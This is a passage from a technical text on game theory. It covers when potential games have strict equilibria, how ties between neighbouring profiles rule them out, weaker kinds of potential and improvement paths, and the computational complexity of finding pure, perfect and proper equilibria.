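One could object that L and R are the same strategy under two names. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, ignore ties of this kind. They call two strategies of a player equivalent if exchanging them never changes anyone's payoff, and call an equilibrium strict if every best reply is equivalent to the equilibrium strategy. By that definition, both games above have strict equilibria.

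Merging equivalent strategies does not help in the next case. Take the three drivers of the previous section, where a driver on road X pays the number of drivers there, and lower the cost of road Y from 2.5 to 2:

| Drivers on X | Potential | Total cost | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 6 | no |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | yes, not strict |
| 2 | −5 | 6 | yes, not strict |
| 3 | −6 | 9 | no |

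With one driver on X, either driver on Y could move there and still pay 2. With two drivers on X, either of them could move to Y and still pay 2. These six profiles attain the potential's maximum of −5, and each has two neighbours that also attain it. They form a ring on the cube of profiles. The other two profiles are not equilibria, so the game has no strict equilibrium.

These ties depend on the exact cost of Y. If Y costs 2.01, the profiles with two drivers on X are strict with margin 0.01. If it costs 1.99, the profiles with one driver on X are strict with the same margin. The game lacks a strict equilibrium only when Y costs exactly 1, 2 or 3.

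### Which ties matter

A tie between two maximisers that are not neighbours does not stop either from being a strict equilibrium, because no single player can move from one to the other. When Y costs 2.5, the drivers' potential has three maximisers, and all three are strict because any two of them differ in the choices of two drivers.

In an extreme case, n players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone receives 1 if the sum is even and 0 if it is odd. The profiles with an even sum, which are half of all profiles, tie for the maximum of the potential. Any single switch makes the sum odd, so each of these profiles is a strict equilibrium with margin 1. With ten players, there are 512 of them. In any game with two strategies per player, at most half of the profiles can be strict equilibria, because two strict equilibria cannot differ in only one player's strategy.

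So a maximiser is strict exactly when none of its neighbours is also a maximiser. To check a potential game:

1. List all profiles at which P has its highest value.
2. For each one, look for a neighbour on the same list. If there is none, the profile is a strict equilibrium, and its smallest difference from a neighbour is the margin.
3. If every maximiser has a neighbour on the list, look for strict local maxima among the remaining profiles.

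Step 3 is necessary because a strict equilibrium may exist below the maximum. Suppose that two players share these payoffs:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two maximisers, (T, L) and (T, C), differ only in the second player's action, and that player is indifferent between them, so neither is a strict equilibrium. The only strict equilibrium is (B, R), with margin 1, although both players would receive more at either maximiser.

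### Why such ties are exceptional

Any function P on the strategy profiles is an exact potential of some game, such as the game in which every player's payoff is P. The potentials of games with M profiles therefore form an M-dimensional space. A tie between neighbours s and t is the equation P(s) = P(t), and there is one such equation for each neighbouring pair. As with payoff ties in the space of all games, the potentials that satisfy at least one of these equations form a set of measure zero. Outside that set, every pure equilibrium is strict. Since every potential game has a pure equilibrium, a generic potential game has a strict one.

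The argument above varies only the potential because the fact that almost all games have no ties does not imply the same for almost all potential games. Potential games have measure zero among all games, so a property of almost all games could fail in every potential game.

A small bonus removes the ties at a chosen maximiser. If every player receives an extra ε > 0 at s* and all other payoffs stay the same, the potential rises by ε at s* and nowhere else. The game still has an exact potential, and s* is now the potential's only maximiser, with margin at least ε. Fudenberg and colleagues use the same bonus in games without a potential. They prove that a profile is a limit of strict equilibria of games converging to the original game if and only if it is a pure equilibrium of the original game. In the tied driving game, a bonus of 0.01 at one of the six equilibria makes that equilibrium strict.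 Its two tied neighbours stop being equilibria, because in each of them a driver can now gain 0.01 by switching to the action that leads to the profile with the bonus.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove that among finite games with an exact potential, those whose potential has a unique maximiser form an open and dense set. Density means that any potential game with several maximisers has games with a unique one arbitrarily close to it, as the bonus shows. Openness means that a unique maximiser stays unique after any sufficiently small change that leaves the game with an exact potential.

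### Maximisers when players make mistakes

Strictness also protects an equilibrium against small mistakes. Suppose player i plays the intended strategy with probability 1 − δᵢ and otherwise picks a strategy at random, where every strategy has a positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero, the games with mistakes have equilibria that approach it. It is strictly perfect if this holds for every such pattern.

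Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show that the maximisers of a potential always include a trembling-hand perfect pure equilibrium, even when ties rule out a strict one. For finite games, their proof runs as follows.

1. The game with mistakes also has an exact potential, namely the expected value of P when the players make those mistakes. It therefore has a maximiser.
2. As the mistakes become rarer, this expected value approaches P at every profile.
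3. There are finitely many profiles, so at least one of them maximises the expected potential for infinitely many stages of the sequence. In the limit that profile maximises P, and it is trembling-hand perfect.

If P has only one maximiser, step 3 leads to the same profile for every pattern of mistakes, so that profile is strictly perfect. With several maximisers the result can depend on which mistakes are more likely. In Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's example, two players again share their payoffs:

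| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four profiles attain the maximum of 1, and from each of them a player can switch strategies and reach another. If the row player might play either T or B by mistake, L is the column player's only best reply. The row player's best reply then depends on how the column player errs. If the column player intends L but plays C with probability 0.02 and R with probability 0.01, T yields 0.99 and B yields 0.98. If the two error probabilities are swapped, B is better. Whatever the row player does at an equilibrium, some pattern of mistakes makes another choice better, so the game has no strictly perfect equilibrium. Of the four maximisers, (T, L) and (B, L) are trembling-hand perfect, but (T, C) and (B, R) are not.

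The two authors also consider essential equilibria. They call an equilibrium essential if every potential game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. They assume that the strategy sets are compact metric spaces, which includes all finite sets, and that the potential is upper semicontinuous, which means it can jump up at a point but not down. Within this class, they prove that every maximiser is essential, and therefore strictly perfect, in a dense set of games that contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. A unique maximiser in a finite game is strict, and therefore also essential and strictly perfect, but in infinite games their result does not imply that a maximiser is strict.

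### Regular equilibria

John Harsanyi introduced regularity, a condition that applies to both mixed and pure equilibria. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) informally describes an equilibrium as regular if all unused strategies do strictly worse and the equilibrium shifts smoothly when payoffs change slightly. In *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* (1981), Van Damme showed that regular equilibria are also essential and trembling-hand perfect.

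For the formal definition, choose for each player i a strategy rᵢ that i uses at the equilibrium. For every other strategy a of player i, define

Fᵢₐ(x) = xᵢ(rᵢ) · xᵢ(a) · [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(rᵢ, x₋ᵢ)],

where xᵢ(a) is the probability that player i uses a. All these expressions are zero at an equilibrium, because player i either doesn't use a or gets the same payoff from a and rᵢ. The equilibrium is regular if the matrix of their partial derivatives with respect to the probabilities xᵢ(a) is invertible there.

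At a pure equilibrium s, every xᵢ(a) is 0 and every xᵢ(rᵢ) is 1. Since Fᵢₐ contains the factor xᵢ(a) = 0, the product rule implies that only its derivative with respect to xᵢ(a) can be nonzero. The matrix is therefore diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the gains from deviating, uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s), and its determinant is their product. No gain is positive at an equilibrium, so the determinant is nonzero exactly when every gain is negative. A pure equilibrium is therefore regular if and only if it is strict. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N×2 Potential Games* (2019) also states this equivalence for potential games. At (A, A) in the coordination game, the gains are −4 and −2, so the determinant is 8. In the tied driving game, two of the three gains are zero at each equilibrium, so the determinant is zero.

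Harsanyi proved that almost all finite games are regular, meaning that all their equilibria are regular. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *Regular Potential Games*, point out that this doesn't settle whether almost all potential games are regular, because potential games have measure zero among all games. The same problem arises within potential games, since games with identical payoffs have measure zero among games with an exact potential, which in turn have measure zero among games with a weighted potential. They prove that in each of these three classes the games that are not regular form a closed set of measure zero. Most of the proof deals with identical payoffs. The result extends to the other two classes because players in a game with a weighted potential have the same best replies, pure and mixed, as they would if their payoffs were the potential itself.

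For pure equilibria, this theorem gives the same conclusion as the counting of tie equations. What it adds concerns the mixed equilibria. A regular game has a finite and odd number of equilibria in total, so the same is true of almost all games in each of the three classes. The driving game in which Y costs 2.5 has seven:

- three strict equilibria, in each of which two drivers take X and one takes Y
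- three equilibria in which one driver takes X for certain and the other two take it with probability 1/2
- one equilibrium in which every driver takes X with probability 3/4.

The number of equilibria is odd because each regular equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices in a regular game sum to +1 (*On Sustainable Equilibria*, 2020). Strict equilibria have index +1. In the driving game, the three equilibria with one certain driver have index −1, and the one in which all three drivers mix has index +1, so the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. A regular game with k strict equilibria therefore has at least k − 1 mixed ones. When Y costs 2, the game is not regular. At each pure equilibrium, a driver who is indifferent between the roads can mix them in any proportion, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

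*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) shows that if all players in a regular potential game continuously adjust towards a best reply to the others' current mixed strategies, they converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. That equilibrium must be strict. For example, if two players both receive 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 otherwise, they also have a mixed equilibrium in which each plays B with probability 1/3, but they reach it only from starting points on a single curve.

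### Games whose rules create ties

None of the genericity results is guaranteed to cover applied games, because their payoffs are not drawn at random. Costs in these games are often whole numbers and options are often identical, so the games may belong to the exceptional set. This limitation is serious, but how much it matters varies from game to game.

Whole numbers make ties more likely. In the driving game, if the cost of Y is a whole number from 1 to 10, three of the ten possible values leave no strict equilibrium. If the cost is a multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 10, only those same three values out of a hundred do. We can learn little about the underlying situation from ties caused by rounding, and more precise measurement may remove them.

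Identical options can create ties that don't depend on the exact payoffs. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on a road with k drivers is c(k), which increases with k. With four drivers, the equilibria have two drivers on each road. A driver who switches takes c(3) instead of c(2), so all six of these profiles are strict. With three drivers, the equilibria have two drivers on one road and one on the other. Either of the two drivers sharing a road can switch and still take c(2), so these equilibria aren't strict, whatever the function c is. The same happens with every odd number of drivers. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't determine whether the equilibria are strict.

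Game trees create ties of this permanent kind too. Suppose that player 1 can end the game at once, which gives both players 2, or let player 2 choose between U, which gives both 1, and D, which gives both 0:

| | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| **End** | 2 | 2 |
| **Continue** | 1 | 0 |

The maximisers (End, U) and (End, D) are tied neighbours because they lead to the same end of the game. Slightly changing the payoffs at the three possible ends doesn't break the tie, so neither this game nor any game with the same tree and sufficiently similar payoffs has a strict equilibrium. The bonus of ε from above would break the tie, but only by assigning different payoffs to the same course of play. Fudenberg and colleagues give a general condition for trees. Changing the payoffs at the ends can make an equilibrium strict only if, for each decision point that play doesn't reach, either an earlier move by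 the same player is enough to rule it out or the choice there makes no difference to anyone.

The genericity of a property therefore has to be established within the class of games that the rules allow. Swenson and colleagues make this point about subclasses of potential games, and Nehzati (2026), in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, notes in a study of smooth games that changes to payoffs must respect any economic restrictions one wants to keep. For congestion games the check is simple. A player who gives up the resources in a set A and takes up those in a set B is indifferent if

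the sum of cᵣ(nᵣ + 1) over r in B = the sum of cᵣ(nᵣ) over r in A,

where A and B have no resource in common and nᵣ is the number of users before the switch. The two sides involve different resources, so if all the costs can vary independently, each tie is a genuine restriction and a generic congestion game has none. If two resources must have the same cost function, the two sides can be equal automatically, as with three drivers on identical roads. Whoever applies the theorem should therefore write out the tie equations under the game's own rules. Any equation that the rules make true automatically marks a tie that small changes cannot remove.

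### Several equilibria and poor payoffs

A potential can have several local maxima, and each is an equilibrium. Players may not reach the highest one, because a player who deviates alone from any other strict equilibrium also loses. If two players each receive 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B), and 0 otherwise, both profiles are strict equilibria, and players at (A, A) can reach the better one only if both switch.

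With ties, an equilibrium can even minimize the potential. In Nash's example, the common payoff of 0 at (b, β) is also the minimum of the potential. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs congestion games with such an equilibrium, where each player has a deviation that changes neither the player's cost nor the potential. A strict equilibrium can't minimize the potential, because its potential is higher than that of all its neighbours.

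A high potential doesn't guarantee high payoffs either, as the Prisoner's Dilemma showed. The maximiser can even be worse for every player than another strict equilibrium. Suppose each player in the coordination game loses 100 whenever the other chooses A. This changes only the terms Wᵢ, so (A, A) is still the potential's only maximiser and a strict equilibrium with margin 2. But the players now receive −96 and −97 there, compared with 2 and 3 at (B, B), which is also strict. But if all players have identical payoffs, P can be the common payoff, and its maximum is the best outcome for everyone.

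## Weaker potentials and improvement paths

The four-cycle test compares the sizes of different players' gains, but the existence proof in the previous section uses only their signs. The proof works for any function that rises, by any amount, whenever a deviator gains. A game that fails the test may therefore still have a function that guarantees a pure equilibrium. The stronger kinds of function are worth trying first because they give more information about strict equilibria.

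### Weighted potentials

With a weighted potential P, when player i deviates, their payoff changes by a positive weight wᵢ times the change in P. We can find the weights from the payoffs by looking at squares, in which players i and j each switch between two strategies. Let Dᵢ be the amount by which j's switch changes i's gain from switching, and Dⱼ the amount by which i's switch changes j's gain. An exact potential requires Dᵢ = Dⱼ on every square, and a weighted potential requires Dᵢ/wᵢ = Dⱼ/wⱼ. So the ratio Dᵢ/Dⱼ must be the same positive number on every square that i and j form, except where both are zero. One set of weights must also fit all pairs of players.

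In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the row player's payoffs doubled, the row player gains 6 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector, so the gain changes by −4 when the opponent switches from cooperating to defecting. The column player's gains are 3 and 1, a change of −2. Dividing these changes by weights of 2 and 1 makes them equal, so those weights work. In matching pennies the changes are 4 and −4, and dividing by positive weights can't make them equal because their signs differ.

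### Ordinal potentials

A function P is an ordinal potential if, under every deviation, it rises when the deviator gains, falls when the deviator loses, and stays the same when the deviator is indifferent. Every weighted potential is ordinal, because multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change a number's sign.

Yildiz gives an ordinal potential for firms that choose quantities of a good, with any price function. Firm i earns qᵢ(Π(Q) − c), where qᵢ is its quantity, Π(Q) is the price when total output is Q, and c is the firms' shared unit cost. The potential is the product of all the quantities times (Π(Q) − c). This equals firm i's payoff multiplied by the product of the other firms' quantities, which stay fixed when i deviates. So as long as every quantity is positive, a deviation by firm i changes the potential and i's payoff in the same direction.

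Suppose production is free, firm 1 sells one or two units, and firm 2 sells one or three. The price is 10, 6, 4 or 3 when the total is two, three, four or five units:

| | Firm 2 sells 1 | Firm 2 sells 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 sells 1** | 10, 10 | 4, **12** |
| **Firm 1 sells 2** | **12**, 6 | **6**, **9** |

Firm 1 gains 2 by selling the second unit, whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 gains 2 by selling three units if firm 1 sells one, and 3 if firm 1 sells two. A change in the other firm's output therefore changes firm 1's gain by 0 and firm 2's gain by 1, so the game has no weighted potential. The product formula gives 10 and 12 in the top row and 12 and 18 in the bottom row, and these values rise with every profitable deviation.

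With an ordinal potential, the pure equilibria are still the local maxima of P, and the strict equilibria are the profiles where P is higher than at every neighbour. But P no longer gives the margin, which must be calculated from the payoffs. At the strict equilibrium, where the firms sell two and three units, P exceeds both neighbouring values by 6, but the firms would lose 2 and 3 by deviating, so the margin is 2.

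### Testing for an ordinal potential

Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, proved that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no weak improvement cycle, which is a closed path on which no deviator loses and at least one gains. Such a cycle rules out an ordinal potential P because P would rise at least once along it and never fall, so P could not return to its starting value.

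Lakheshar and Rezagholi turn this condition into an algorithm, which also constructs the potential when there is one.

1. Draw an arrow for every deviation that doesn't lower the deviator's payoff. A tie gives arrows in both directions.
2. Put two profiles in the same group if one can follow arrows from each of them to the other.
3. If any arrow inside a group has a positive gain, stop, because the game has no ordinal potential. That arrow and the route back to its start form a weak improvement cycle.
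4. Otherwise, arrange the groups so that all arrows between them point forward. Give a group the value 0 if no arrow enters it. For any other group, add the gain on each incoming arrow to the value of the group it comes from, and take the largest of these sums.

In the two-firm game, each profile forms its own group. The profile where both sell one unit gets 0, the next two get 2 each, and the equilibrium gets the larger of 2 + 3 and 2 + 2, which is 5. These values differ from the product formula's, but the two functions change in the same direction along every edge.

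The running time is proportional to the number of profiles and arrows, so it grows exponentially with the number of players, as the payoff table does.

Lakheshar and Rezagholi also apply step 4 to games that fail step 3. They ignore the gains inside each group and use the resulting function as every player's payoff. A strict equilibrium of the original game stays strict, with a margin at least as large, because its new value exceeds each neighbour's by at least the deviator's original loss. But the change can also create equilibria. All four profiles of matching pennies belong to one group, so both players receive 0 everywhere in the new game and every profile becomes an equilibrium. One therefore still has to check any equilibrium of the modified game against the original payoffs.

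### Finite improvement paths

An improvement path is a sequence of deviations, each of which raises the deviator's payoff. If a game has an ordinal potential P, then P rises at every step of such a path, so the path can't repeat a profile. In a game with M profiles, the path therefore has at most M − 1 steps. If nobody can extend the path, no player can gain by deviating from its last profile, so that profile is a pure equilibrium.

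This proof doesn't depend on how P changes when the deviating player is indifferent. It therefore also works for a generalized ordinal potential, which must rise whenever a deviator gains but may rise, fall or stay the same when the deviator is indifferent. Every improvement path is then finite, which Monderer and Shapley call the finite improvement property.

Conversely, every finite game with no infinite improvement path has a generalized ordinal potential. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, constructs one by counting. For each profile s, let P(s) be the number of profiles from which some improvement path leads to s, including s itself. If a player gains by moving from s to t, then any profile that leads to s also leads to t, so P(t) is at least P(s). P(t) also counts t, which P(s) can't, because an improvement path from t back to s would create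 a cycle that players could follow forever. So P(t) is greater than P(s), and P is a generalized ordinal potential.

An easier construction for a payoff table removes profiles in rounds. Round 0 removes every profile from which nobody can gain. Each later round removes the profiles from which every profitable deviation leads to a profile removed in an earlier round. If some profiles are never removed, the game has an improvement cycle. Otherwise, let P be minus the number of the round in which a profile is removed. The round number is the length of the longest improvement path from that profile, the quantity Milchtaich uses for the same theorem in the 2026 paper on acyclic games.

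Without ties, a generalized ordinal potential is also an ordinal potential. Every deviation changes the deviating player's payoff. If the payoff rises, P rises. If it falls, P falls, because the reverse deviation would raise both. A finite game with no ties and only finite improvement paths therefore has an ordinal potential, and every improvement path that no player can extend ends at a strict equilibrium.

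### A tie that rules out an ordinal potential

Monderer and Shapley use this game to show that ties make a difference:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 (=) | **2**, 0 (=) |
| **B** | **2**, 0 | 0, **1** |

From (T, L), the row player gains 1 by moving to (B, L). The column player then gains 1 by moving to (B, R), and the row player gains 2 by moving to (T, R), where the path ends. The game has no other profitable deviations, so every improvement path is part of this one. Milchtaich's counting function gives the four profiles the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the order of the path.

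The only pure equilibrium is (T, R), where the column player is indifferent between R and L. An ordinal potential would therefore need the same value at (T, L) and (T, R). But it would also have to rise three times on the way from (T, L) to (T, R), so the game has no ordinal potential.

This game also shows that a strict maximum of a generalized ordinal potential need not be a strict equilibrium. The counting function has a unique maximiser at (T, R), well above both neighbours, but (T, R) is not strict. The converse does hold, since every deviation from a strict equilibrium lowers the deviating player's payoff, which makes the equilibrium a strict local maximum of any generalized ordinal potential. Anyone who finds a maximum with this kind of function therefore still has to check the payoffs for ties.

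If we swap the names L and R, the game has the same pattern of gains and ties as the third table in the first section, so here too a tiny change in one payoff can make the equilibrium strict or remove it.

### Weak acyclicity

Some games have improvement cycles from which the players can escape. A game is weakly acyclic if every profile has at least one improvement path leading to a pure equilibrium. Milchtaich's 1996 paper studies congestion games in which each player uses a single resource and has a different payoff function. Suppose two players each choose one of three places, A, B or C. Player 1 gets 3 from being alone at A, 0 from sharing A, 2 from B and 1 from C. Player 2 gets 3 from being alone at B, 0 from sharing B, 2 from A and 1 from C.

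| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 2 | **3**, **3** | **3**, 1 |
| **B** | **2**, **2** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **C** | 1, 2 | 1, **3** | 1, 1 |

The players can cycle through (C, B), (B, B), (B, C), (A, C), (A, A), (C, A) and back to (C, B), and the player who deviates gains 1 at every step. So the game has no generalized ordinal potential. But (A, B) and (B, A) are strict equilibria with margin 1, and the players can reach one of them from every other profile in at most two moves.

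On four of the six steps, the deviator passes over a better option. If deviators always switch to a best reply, the players can't cycle here, and Milchtaich proves the same for all two-player games of this type. With three players, cycles can occur even when every deviator switches to a best reply. *Cournot tatonnement and potentials* (Kukushkin, 2014) defines a Cournot potential as a ranking of profiles that rises whenever a player improves by switching to a best reply. A finite game has one exactly when every path of such moves is finite.

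Milchtaich proves that n players sharing r resources can reach a pure equilibrium from any starting profile in at most r·n(n + 1)/2 best-reply moves, provided that no player's payoff from a resource rises when more players use it. With ten players and five resources, the bound is 275 moves in a game with 9,765,625 profiles.

The players don't have to know the right order of moves. Suppose that each player who isn't playing a best reply has a probability of at least ε of moving next, that each tied best reply has the same minimum probability, and that a path of at most L moves to an equilibrium always exists. Then the probability of not reaching an equilibrium within mL moves is at most (1 − εᴸ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. The players therefore eventually reach an equilibrium, but the bound is little help in estimating how soon, because εᴸ can be as small as 10⁻²⁷⁵ when ε = 0.1 and L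 = 275.

Weakly acyclic games with ties may have no strict equilibrium. Game trees in which players observe all earlier moves are always weakly acyclic, but best replies can still cycle in them. This happens in the following game, which is based on an example in Milchtaich's 2026 paper. Player 1 chooses Left or Right, and player 2 then chooses l or r. Player 2's plan lr, for example, means l after Left and r after Right.

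| | ll | lr | rl | rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Right** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

From (Left, rl), player 1 moves to Right, player 2 switches to lr, player 1 moves back to Left, and player 2 switches back to rl. Each move is a best reply. The cycle is possible only because player 2 keeps changing the plan for the branch that player 1 didn't choose. If player 2 changes only the choice that affects the current outcome, the players reach (Right, rr), the only pure equilibrium. This equilibrium isn't strict, because lr gives player 2 the same payoff as rr when player 1 plays Right.

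Milchtaich notes that Young's 1993 definition of weak acyclicity requires the equilibrium at the end of the path to be strict. The definitions with and without this requirement are equivalent in games without ties, but a theorem about weakly acyclic games guarantees a strict equilibrium in general only under Young's definition.

One can check a payoff table for weak acyclicity by marking all pure equilibria, then repeatedly marking every profile from which a profitable deviation leads to a marked one. The game is weakly acyclic if this procedure marks every profile. Marking only the strict equilibria at the start shows whether the players can always reach a strict equilibrium. Zhao and Chai (2024), in *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications*, point out that when a game is described by a short set of rules instead of a table, checking weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete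 in the worst case, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

We can use sufficient conditions to establish weak acyclicity without the search. Milchtaich's 2026 paper reports that a finite game is weakly acyclic if every smaller game formed by deleting strategies has exactly one pure equilibrium. Having at least one in each smaller game is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, three players in a ring each choose 0 or 1. A player prefers 1, except when the next player chooses 1 and the one after that chooses 0. The six profiles in which the players don't all make the same choice form a best-reply cycle, but from three of them, one player can switch to 1 and reach the strict equilibrium where everyone chooses 1.

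### How the properties compare

The properties form a chain:

exact potential ⇒ weighted potential ⇒ ordinal potential ⇒ generalized ordinal potential ⇔ finite improvement property ⇒ weak acyclicity ⇒ a pure equilibrium exists.

| Property | Which profiles are pure equilibria | Which profiles are strict equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Exact potential | The local maxima of P | The strict local maxima, and P gives the margin |
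| Weighted potential | The local maxima of P | The strict local maxima, and P gives the margin once we apply the weights |
| Ordinal potential | The local maxima of P | The strict local maxima, but P doesn't give the margin |
| Generalized ordinal potential | All local maxima of P, and possibly other profiles | Only strict local maxima, but not necessarily all of them |
| Weak acyclicity | At least one profile | Possibly none if there are ties |

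None of these properties alone guarantees a strict equilibrium, as the game in which everyone always receives 0 showed. Each of them does guarantee one if the game has no ties.

None of the one-way arrows holds in reverse. The rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma has a weighted potential but no exact one, the two-firm game has an ordinal but no weighted one, and Monderer and Shapley's game has only a generalized one. The game with three places is weakly acyclic but has an improvement cycle. The counterexample for the last arrow is matching pennies with an extra strategy, Out, for each player. Both players get 0 if both choose Out and −5 if only one does. (Out, Out) is a strict equilibrium with margin 5, but players who start by showing coins never gain by switching to Out, so their improving moves follow the original cycle forever. A game can therefore fail every test in this section and still have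 a strict equilibrium.

### Searching along improvement paths

The finite improvement property also gives a way to find a pure equilibrium. The search starts at any profile and repeatedly switches one player to a strategy that raises that player's payoff, until nobody can gain by deviating. With n players and m strategies each, checking a profile takes at most n(m − 1) comparisons. The last profile is a pure equilibrium, but it must be checked for ties to determine whether it is strict. The search can end at a tied equilibrium even if the game has a strict one elsewhere.

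The number of steps is harder to control. Suppose n players have two strategies each, and we list their strategy profiles so that consecutive profiles differ in one player's choice. Every player's payoff is the current profile's position in the list. For three players, the list can be 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. A search that starts at 000 can go through all eight profiles, although the first player could have moved from 000 to 100 in one step. With 20 players, going through the whole list takes 1,048,575 steps.

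Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) show in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that some congestion games have starting profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so players can't avoid a long path by choosing their moves well. Finding an equilibrium that players can reach from a given starting profile is PSPACE-complete.

A different method might find an equilibrium without following a path. Whether it can do so quickly is in doubt only for games with many players and a compact description, such as a road network with its delay functions, because an algorithm can simply search an explicit table. Fabrikant and colleagues answer this question using the class PLS (polynomial local search). A problem in PLS has a set of candidate solutions, each with neighbours, and two algorithms that run in time polynomial in the length of the problem's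 description. One computes a candidate's score, and the other finds a neighbour with a better score or reports that there is none. The task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour.

Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game fits this definition, with profiles as candidates and Rosenthal's potential as the score. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that the problem is PLS-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PLS. Their proof starts from a known PLS-complete problem in which each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three variables and has a weight. A clause is satisfied if its variables are not all equal. The task is to find an assignment where changing any one variable can't raise the total weight of the satisfied clauses.

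This becomes a congestion game if each variable is a player and each clause has two resources. A true variable uses the first resource of every clause that contains it, and a false variable uses the second. A resource has zero cost when it has one or two users, and when it has three, each user's cost is the clause's weight w. All three variables share a resource exactly when the clause is unsatisfied. A player's cost is the total weight of the unsatisfied clauses that contain it, and the player gains by switching exactly when the switch raises the satisfied weight. The pure equilibria are therefore the solutions of the original problem.

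These games can have ties, but the problem stays hard without them. To remove the ties, we give each variable x a partner and add a two-variable clause of weight 0 that is satisfied if x and its partner differ. We then multiply the original weights, which are whole numbers, by a large power of two, and add a different smaller power of two to the weight of each clause, old and new. Every switch now changes whether at least one clause is satisfied, and different powers of two can't cancel, so no player is ever indifferent. The additions are too small to reverse a strict preference from the original problem. Finding a strict equilibrium is therefore PLS-complete too, even in congestion games where every pure equilibrium is strict.

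Fabrikant and colleagues also prove that the problem is PLS-complete if all players have the same strategies, or if the strategies are routes through a network between different endpoints. It is easy if all players travel through a network from the same start to the same destination and delays never fall as traffic grows. For n drivers, one replaces each road with n copies that each have room for one driver. The first copy has delay c(1), the second c(2), and so on. A standard algorithm then finds the way to send all n drivers through this new network with the smallest total delay, which maximises Rosenthal's potential. In the driving game where Y has a delay of 2.5, the copies of X have delays of 1, 2 and 3. The three smallest delays are 1, 2 and 2.5, so two drivers again take X and one takes Y.

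Settling for an approximate or mixed equilibrium doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* proves that it is also PLS-complete to find a profile of a congestion game at which no player can cut their cost by more than a given factor. Allowing players to randomise makes the problem no harder, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. But Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is CLS-complete, even if delays are proportional to traffic. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class that contains the search for a mixed equilibrium in two-player games.

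All these results concern the worst case, so a particular search may still be fast. But new applications keep producing hard cases. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes a game in which each agent is either in or out. Improvement paths in this game can be exponentially long in the number of agents, and finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

### Finding perfect and proper equilibria

If ties rule out a strict equilibrium, one can look for a pure equilibrium that withstands at least some pattern of rare mistakes, such as the trembling-hand perfect equilibria introduced in the previous section. A proper equilibrium meets a stronger condition: it withstands a pattern in which players make mistakes that lose more payoff much less often than mistakes that lose less. A strict equilibrium is both perfect and proper, because each player's strategy is better than every alternative by a positive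 margin, and sufficiently rare mistakes can't change that.

Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, prove that every finite game with an exact potential has a pure proper equilibrium. They also prove that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is PLS-complete when the game has a compact description, so in this sense the refined equilibria are no harder to find than ordinary ones. To find a perfect equilibrium, their method gives each mistake a probability ε and leaves ε as a variable. Expected payoffs are then polynomials in ε. For sufficiently small ε, the larger of two payoffs is the one with the larger coefficient on the lowest power of ε where they differ. Players switch to best replies under this comparison until nobody can gain.

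The game in the previous section that has no strictly perfect equilibrium is an example. Both players receive the same payoff, which is 1, 1 and 0 across row T and 1, 0 and 1 across row B. At (T, C) the column player is indifferent between L and C. If the row player plays B by mistake with probability ε, L yields 1 and C yields 1 − ε, so the column player switches to L. If the column player then makes each of the two possible mistakes with probability ε, T and B both yield 1 − ε. Neither player gains by switching, so the search ends at (T, L), which is perfect.

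Checking whether a proposed equilibrium is perfect can be harder than finding a perfect one. In an identical-payoff game with a fixed number of players and a payoff table, one can find a perfect equilibrium by taking the largest entry after introducing the mistakes. But deciding whether a given pure profile is perfect is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly), even with three players who have identical payoffs. The difficulty arises only from ties, because a strict equilibrium is always perfect and n(m − 1) comparisons are enough to confirm that a profile is strict.

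Finding a pure equilibrium and finding a perfect one, which allows for players' mistakes, can take very different amounts of time. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues construct potential games in which best replies lead quickly to a pure equilibrium but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one. In other games, the search that includes mistakes is fast, while ordinary best replies take exponentially long. For congestion games in which all players travel between the same two points, both kinds of equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

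## Guarantees that need no potential

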